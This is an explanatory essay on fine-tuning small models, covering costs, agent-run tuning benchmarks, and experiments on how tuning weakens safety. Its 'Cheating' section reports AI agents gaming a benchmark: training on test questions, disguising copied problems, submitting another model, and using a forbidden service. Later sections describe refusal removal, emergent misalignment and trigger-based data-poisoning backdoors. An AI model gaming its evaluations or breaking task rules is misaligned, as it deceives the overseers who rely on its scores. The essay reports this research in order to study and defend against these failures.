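Small specialised models do best on narrow tasks with clear right answers and plenty of examples. Justin Zhao and colleagues tested this in *LoRA Land* (2024). They took ten open-weight models of roughly 2 to 8 billion weights and used LoRA to tune each one separately for 31 tasks, such as classifying text or extracting facts from it. Of the 310 resulting models, 224 beat GPT-4 on their own task. GPT-4 kept its lead in programming and in broad tests of knowledge. The researchers worked at Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning, and the comparison favoured their product because the small models were trained on examples of each task, while GPT-4 had only a short prompt. A company choosing between the two would also need results for GPT-4 with the kind of prompting that Nori and colleagues used.

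A specialist model may be cheaper than a general one even when the general one is as good. Let F be the fixed cost of building and testing the specialist, and let g and s be the costs of handling one request with the general and the specialist model. The specialist pays for itself after F / (g − s) requests. Suppose each request uses 2,000 tokens, the general model costs $2 per million tokens and the specialist $0.15, and F is $1,000. A business with 250,000 requests a day saves $925 a day and recovers the $1,000 in just over a day. A hobbyist with 100 requests a day saves 37 cents a day and would need more than seven years to recover it. By then the general model would be far cheaper, which would remove most of the saving.

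In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told them it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and another powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main proprietary model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

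The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes this adoption to low cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the leading American systems. The chairs wanted to warn about dependence on China, but their account of how companies use the models comes largely from the companies themselves. The fact that engineers with large budgets chose the tuned models is indirect evidence that they work well enough, but it does not show how a general model would have scored on the same jobs. The companies used them for summaries, support conversations and code, which suit specialised models because the volumes are huge and there are plenty of private records to learn from.

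Tuned models also have to be maintained and eventually replaced. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most of its other uses almost at once. A company that relies on a prompt can move to a better general model in an afternoon, but one that has tuned a model must repeat the tuning and the tests. Narrowly tuned models also do worse than general ones when requests vary. For example, a model tuned to summarise refund disputes may do badly when a guest reports a gas leak.

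### What extra examples can teach

Fine-tuning needs few examples to change the form of a model's answers. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model with 65 billion weights into a passable assistant using only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Changing style and format is the most dependable use of fine-tuning for a non-expert. A few hundred good examples can get a model to answer in a house style, fill in a form correctly or always return the same kind of table.

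Tuning can make a model look better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving showed that tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the raters often failed to notice that the content was wrong. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding more examples.

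This matters for judging what amateurs build, since many of them test a model by chatting with it. But the finding applies mainly to broad imitation. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on examples aimed at one kind of factual question, performance on those questions improved. Later work showed that models learn more from a strong model's full reasoning than from its finished answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek tuned a Qwen model of 32 billion weights on reasoning written by its R1 model, and the tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model reached 47%.

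Companies also seem to consider imitation valuable. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models on a large scale. Training a suitable base model on a more capable model's outputs can evidently transfer a lot of skill, though industrial collection is very different from what a hobbyist does with a few thousand chat logs.

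New facts are harder to add by tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tuned a model on mixtures of facts it could already recall and facts it could not. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. One explanation is that such training rewards a model for stating things its existing weights do not support. For a company handbook or a price list, it is usually better to attach the document to the model than to tune the model on it. Whoever maintains the document can then correct a price by editing one line.

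### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on an automatic grader's scores. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or only makes the model succeed more often at tasks the base model could already do occasionally.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

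pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt. With many attempts, the base models caught up and often went ahead, because they could solve some problems that the trained versions never solved. Many attempts can reveal even rare successes, since a base model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more likely without extending the range of problems a model could solve.

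In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen mathematics model gained about 21 points on a standard test after training with randomly awarded marks, compared with about 29 points after training with correct marks. Random marks contain no information about mathematics, so most of this gain must have come from habits the model already had. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random marks, which suggests that researchers should not generalise from Qwen alone.

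By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied problems in *ProRL* (2025). The trained model solved some tasks, especially logic puzzles, that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to using pass@k as the measure. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number in a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning or luck, so pass@k may overstate base models' ability. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage.

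Both sides may be right about different amounts of training. A short run on one kind of problem mostly makes existing skills more reliable, while a long and varied run can probably build new ones. The Nvidia run took about 16,000 processor-hours, which would cost $40,000 to $48,000 at a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour. A company could afford that, but it is well above the usual hobby budget. Reliability is also valuable in itself, because someone who cannot check 256 answers to find the five correct ones needs a model that is right most of the time.

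The dispute also affects how developers should test a model before they publish its weights. If tuning mainly draws out ability the model already has, a developer can estimate what others will get from it by sampling many attempts and looking for rare successes. This method will miss some abilities if long training adds new ones.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Builders can also improve a model's results by giving it tools, better prompts or a scaffold. Tom Davidson and colleagues compared such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. If P(C) is the performance of a model pretrained with compute C, and a technique raises this to P*, the gain is the number G for which:

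P(G × C) = P*

In 2021, OpenAI researchers sampled many answers to school mathematics problems from a model with 6 billion weights and trained a second model to pick the best. The pair slightly outperformed a single model about 30 times the size, with 175 billion weights. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The techniques included fine-tuning on better data, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

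These gains do not simply multiply, because two techniques may correct the same errors and researchers usually measured each one on the benchmark where it worked best. Some techniques also shift compute from training to use, since sampling a hundred answers takes a hundred times as much compute as sampling one. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, so a builder who adds step-by-step prompting to a 2026 model will gain less than one who did so in 2022. The study's broader point still holds: users with modest budgets can improve on a newly released model's score.

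### What tuning makes a model lose

Tuning can also destroy abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the chosen dataset, but other tasks depend on the same weights. If the dataset contains no examples of those tasks, the training procedure does not detect the damage. A model tuned intensively on legal summaries may get worse at arithmetic or start answering casual questions in the form of a legal summary. Tuning can weaken trained refusals in the same way.

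How much a model forgets during tuning depends on the training method. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models for programming and mathematics. Full fine-tuning improved the target skills more in most settings, while LoRA preserved more of the models' other abilities. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on sample answers for the same gain on the new task. They traced the difference to how far training shifts the model's answers from its original ones. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model itself produced, so the tuned model tends to stay close to the original.

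Builders can limit forgetting by mixing general examples into the dataset or training for less time. With LoRA, they can also switch the adapter off for everything except the intended task. But builders who test only the target task will not see what the model has lost, so they will not know they need these steps. Forgetting may not matter for a model that only fills in one form.

### Agents that do the tuning

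Since 2025 AI agents have been able to do much of the technical work of fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. It received no starter code or training data, and had to find or write its own. It could run the test's evaluation script while working, but could not train on the test questions, alter the script or substitute another model.

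Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with each of seven tests, making 28 tasks. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for software), creative writing and health advice. They ran the leading agents three times on each task.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which at first solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove test questions. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and finished the training, but the new model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent fixed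 this and trained again on 30,000 examples, and the final model solved 37.3% of 150 problems. The fees for the agent itself came to $4.62.

Processor time cost up to about $30 per task. Agent fees were $600 to $750 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than $35 per run for several OpenAI models. A run probably covered all 28 tasks, which would put the fee for Claude Opus 4.6 at $21 to $27 per task.

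Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the AI agents at tuning base models, and the models it tuned had a weighted average score of 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few examples, and the official versions, which their developers had tuned for general use, scored 51.1%. Yet on function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own tuned version. An agent-tuned version of Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, against 84% for the official version. Rank and colleagues also report a win on a science test, 33% to 31%, but the test has only 448 questions, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

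The low average and the high function-calling score don't conflict, because they measure different things. Google tuned Gemma for conversation, programming, safety and many languages, among other things, and a gain in one area could weaken another. The agent had a single target, and its score didn't drop if the model lost other abilities. Function calling also suits quick tuning. The test requires exact syntax, which the base models almost never produced, so a large part of the task is learning a format. Competition mathematics requires long chains of correct reasoning, which ten hours of training did little to improve.

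Rank and colleagues weight each test by the inverse of the gap between the base and official models, so the tests that official tuning improved least count most. Their published scores imply weights of about 7.5% for function calling and 23% for competition mathematics. Raising function calling from 1.5% to 89% therefore adds only 6.5 points to the average. On the other six tests together, models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 19%, the same as untrained models with examples in the prompt. In March 2026, ten hours of automated training did no better on most tasks than adding a few well-chosen examples to the prompt, which anyone can do.

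Results also varied from run to run. On function calling, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 17.8 points, and GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Someone who ran such an agent only once could have got anything from an excellent model to a useless one.

### Cheating

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. Rank and colleagues used a second AI model to inspect each run's code and data, and it flagged 23 cases of contamination among agents they added later in the study. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the whole science test ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, was flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official tuned model instead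 of its own.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule. Early in one run, it noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data, but after hours of failed attempts it used the service anyway. By then, the instruction was probably no longer in its context window. It also often trained on function-calling test questions, because the public dataset containing them is labelled "train".

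Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the base model's score, so the detected cheating did not inflate the results. But their AI judge can make mistakes, and part of the 89% score might still be suspect if no other agents had reproduced it. Several other agents have since averaged above 90% on function calling across all four base models.

### Stronger agents later in 2026

The average score has risen quickly. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine-learning conference ICML, the best agent scored 27.9%, and newer models have scored well above that. Some of the progress came from better scaffolds. In the original study, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, although the choice of scaffold made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5.

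*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds the practices of experienced engineers into the agent's scaffold. The agent must look at the test's format before preparing data, try a small training run before a large one, read 15 random answers after each evaluation and log every experiment. With the same GPT-5.4 model, this raised the average score from 23.21% to 26.94%. With the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average rose more, from 12.13% to 19.58%.

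Yu and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, using one of the four base models. The full system scored 32.6%, and an agent with none of the components scored 26.7%. Removing only the training component lowered the score to 20.2%, and removing only the evaluation component lowered it to 24.0%, both below the score of the agent with none. Incomplete expert advice may therefore be worse than no advice, though the differences come from a small set of tasks.

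Training can also give this skill to a model that anyone can download. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, collected 324 successful tuning sessions by stronger models and used them to train an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Its average score rose from 13.08% to 29.95%, slightly above the 27.80% that GPT-5.5 achieved in the same set-up. At half a byte per weight, a model of this size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, so a well-equipped home computer could hold it. Most of its early gains came from correcting the format of answers. In the weaker runs, a common fault was a model that never learned to mark the end of its answers and so kept writing.

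*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports the highest average among these studies, 39.02%, using the GLM-5.2 model. Its scaffold draws candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so that the agent can tell which change helped. The same model scored 31.70% in an ordinary scaffold, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.23% without special help. The table compares the scores on each test.

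| Test (scores in %) | Base models | Base models shown examples | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
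| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

In March the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, and by November this had risen to 72%. The new agents also clearly outperformed prompting with examples on every test. Studies differ in their processors and helper software, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Stronger general models have come out since, so the remaining gap may already be smaller. It is widest in creative writing and competition mathematics, where Gao and colleagues found successful runs were rare or depended on a larger model as teacher.

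Each of these agents produced 28 separate specialists, one for each pair of model and test. The official versions each do well on all seven tests, but no agent produced a single model that did. A score of 51% would therefore not mean that an agent could replace a developer's post-training team. This kind of tuning is also only one part of automating research inside AI laboratories.

### What the user still has to decide

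These agents remove what used to be the main obstacle for someone without machine-learning training. They write the training program, find public data, recover from crashes and choose the settings, for perhaps $30 to $60 a task. But in every experiment the researchers had already decided what the model should do and supplied an automatic test of whether it did. A shop owner who wants "better replies to customers" has neither a defined goal nor a test. The owner must decide whether a better reply is shorter, more accurate or more likely to prevent a refund, and an agent will optimise whichever one the test measures.

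Suitable data are also hard to find. The agents in these studies used public datasets made for well-known tests, but few such datasets cover how a particular clinic or workshop works. The relevant examples are in private records, so someone who knows the field must pick out the good ones and have the right to use them.

The test also has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that trains on the test questions will report an excellent score, and its owner may not notice the problem until customers complain. The simplest protection is to keep some examples on another computer and use them only at the end. The test also needs enough questions to give a precise score. For a true success rate p and n test questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 80%, two standard errors are about 18 points for a 20-question test and 4 points for a 400-question test. Many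 of the improvements a builder hopes to see are smaller than 18 points, so a 20-question test can't reliably detect them.

A careful builder would try the current general model with a good prompt and a few examples before tuning a model, then test both on the same hidden questions. Li, Nori and Jeong, each working with colleagues, found experts who had skipped some version of this comparison or made it unfairly. The comparison costs a few dollars, and the general model will often do better on varied work.

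## Experiments on how fine-tuning changes a model's safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's skills as well as its refusals of harmful requests. Some builders weaken the refusals on purpose. Others do so by accident, or train on data in which somebody else has planted harmful material. Researchers have reproduced all three cases in the laboratory, usually by tuning a model and then counting how many harmful requests it answers.

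### Removing refusals on purpose

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They trained two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights, each on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The share of requests that received an answer graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's own service.

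The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the models had generalised from ten cases to almost any harmful request. In its policy brief on the same experiments, Stanford HAI concludes that this kind of tuning teaches the model nothing new and only uncovers behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for that safety training, yet five updates to the Llama-2 model's weights undid much of it.

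OpenAI's automatic check on customers' training data flagged none of the harmful examples, even in a set of 100. GPT-4, used as a grader, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that passed every filter they tried, including GPT-4, and training on these removed the model's refusals about as thoroughly. Screening also doesn't stop anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model themselves.

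These models are now old, and each experiment used only a few training settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Eight involved training, two of those on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal signals while it ran. For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings, as a determined attacker might. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth.

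They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective method. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One Mistral model had scored 0.64 before any tampering, so some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests to begin with.

Without the condition about general knowledge, one search for harmful-sounding answers cut Qwen3-8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will answer a dangerous question but will often get the answer wrong. Even with the condition, the harmfulness score measures only whether the model is willing to answer and whether the answer is plausible. A model that lacks the knowledge to do something harmful is no more useful to an attacker once it stops refusing, so separate tests of dangerous ability are needed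 to show whether its instructions would work.

Results from models of this size may also not hold for models with a trillion weights. Hossain and colleagues began to test this with two larger models. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion versions, so size gave no protection in this range. Much larger models cost more to tune, but they also contain more knowledge, so the same loss of refusals would matter more.

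Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. On the two chat models, four of the seven changed the average score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04. A hardened version of Llama-3-8B released by another team lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it got only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version.

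The defences worked better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one method cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. This could help companies that host fine-tuning, because they can cap training length and screen out most harmful data. It does little to protect published weights, because anyone who has them can train for longer.

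### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. Neither dataset is meant to change a model's safety, but one pass through either weakened the models' refusals. The table gives the share of the 330 harmful requests whose answers received the most harmful grade. The rates before tuning differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.

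| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model may forget its safety training as it forgets other skills, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Making larger changes to the weights at each training step generally weakened safety more. The fine-tuned models were more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful request.

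In the 2026 tests, fine-tuning newer models on harmless data still raised their harmfulness scores, while reducing their abilities only slightly. The chat version of Llama-3-8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after this tuning and 0.85 after malicious tuning. These scores come from the worst of 40 combinations of settings, so a builder who uses the default settings will probably see less damage.

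A well-meaning builder may never find out that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety. Qi and colleagues imagine somebody who tunes a model as a study aid for high-school students and trusts the original developer's safety work. The builder confirms that the model now explains chemistry better but doesn't test whether it will help with a fraud, so a student may be the first to try.

A few spot checks would not show whether a fine-tuned model is safe. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave seriously harmful answers to 16.1% of harmful requests. If a builder tried five such requests at random on a model with that rate, the chance of seeing no seriously harmful answer would be 0.839^5, or about 42%. It would take 18 requests to bring that chance below 5%. Builders also need to try the same requests on the original model to tell whether tuning caused the problem.

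Stanford HAI recommended in 2024 that companies warn customers that a model may stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. Builders can reduce this risk by adding examples of harmful requests and proper refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples did no better, with a rate of 22.1%.

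### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow bad habit

A tuned model can also start to misbehave without being asked. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, deceptive or dangerous. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

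The eight questions were chosen by the researchers, which could exaggerate the effect. On a longer list fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In control experiments, a model tuned on secure code stayed normal, so training on code alone was not the cause. A model tuned on the same insecure code also stayed normal when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure-code model seems to have learned deceit towards the user and applied it elsewhere. It still refused most harmful requests, so this effect differs from a loss of refusals.

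Other teams soon reproduced the result. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. In a version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. The effect therefore occurs in different models and with training data other than code, and more capable models do not seem to be immune.

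*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven from question to question. The researchers could partly predict which questions would trigger it by looking at the original model's internal activity before any narrow tuning. If this result holds up, a developer might be able to find a model's weak points before customers start to train it.

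The damage can also be repaired, at least on the surface. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour in a misaligned model. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work showed such remedies can leave some misalignment in place, so that the model behaves well on ordinary questions and badly on those that resemble its training data. A model tuned on insecure code could pass a general safety test and still misbehave when given a program.

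The danger for amateur builders is carelessly collected data. Someone who gathers thousands of answers from a forum may include many that are confidently wrong or misleading. However, the experiments used datasets made up almost entirely of bad answers, and a dataset with a few mistakes is a much milder case.

### Harm that somebody else planted

Builders often train on datasets published by strangers, who can plant examples that teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues showed that backdoors can be hard to detect. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor, and on their usual safety test it gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When they added the trigger to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%.

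Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that adding good data to a small amount of bad data can strengthen a backdoor rather than dilute it. In their main experiment, they told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users or for no named user. A copy trained on the combined lists answered 72% of test questions in German when the name Michael appeared, and none when it did not.

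Longer training does not explain this, because the model still produced no German when it trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it produced German at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect.

The likely reason is a kind of confusion that the clean data resolves. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can attribute the hidden German habit to either. It attributes the habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the habit therefore stays out of ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

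L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. The formula captures only the general pattern, since a second model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the German habit without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

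Answering in German is harmless, but the researchers found the same pattern with misalignment. In their poisoned examples, a model was instructed to game the marking scheme on trivial tasks and did so. Some developers use such instructions hoping that the model will link the bad behaviour to the request and avoid it otherwise. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the examples made up only a fifth of a dataset of the same size, and the model's own honest answers made up the rest, the rate was 15.7% under that instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary one.

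The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. The rate was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions and 6.0% when it was school mathematics problems, the latter no higher than with poison alone. The misalignment figures come from the worst point in each training run. The language experiments covered only two small models, nearly always tuned with LoRA. Nobody has shown the effect in a frontier model or in a dataset that real builders use.

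Even so, the result means that a builder who trains a test model on a suspicious file and sees nothing wrong cannot conclude that the file is safe to mix with others. Testing the final model is better, but the tester would have to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before combining datasets, though they have not tested this. The practical defence for a non-expert is to prefer data from a source they have reason to trust.

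### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals are fragile because the knowledge the model refuses to share remains in its weights. Developers could instead keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first used a list of keywords to find and remove documents about biology that could help with weapons. In one version they deleted every document the list flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. In another they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

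The researchers tested the models with exam questions on related but fairly harmless biology, not on weapons themselves. They dropped questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. Earlier post-training safeguards, they report, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics either, though it quickly broke a leading post-training safeguard. Where dangerous knowledge is concerned, filtering therefore protects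 against the accidental loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found.

An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect finding the training text to be harder. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It is still unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

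Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding a post-training safeguard blocked this, but combining the abstract with further training defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has the right document gains less from the model, though the model could still help them understand it.

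Filtering pretraining data also does little to prevent bad tendencies. When other teams removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request requires no particular knowledge. Their models were small, text-only and not trained as assistants, so the experiment does not show how well filtering works on frontier models.

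A much larger test came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want its published weights to increase hacking ability beyond what existing models could do. It therefore removed material related to computer security and kept the general programming data. Moonshot then measured the effect with a test of exploiting real, recently disclosed software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

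The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason it did not cancel more may be that Moonshot filtered later in training than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the start. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and from reinforcement learning. The new model was built on the same base as K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

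The other likely reason is that hacking depends more on general skill than on specific facts. A model that can read a large program, reason about its errors and run tools for hours has most of what it needs to exploit a flaw. Maier notes that Moonshot did not set out to train a hacker, and that the ability grew along with the model's other training. Removing the hacking ability completely might mean losing much of the programming ability that customers want.

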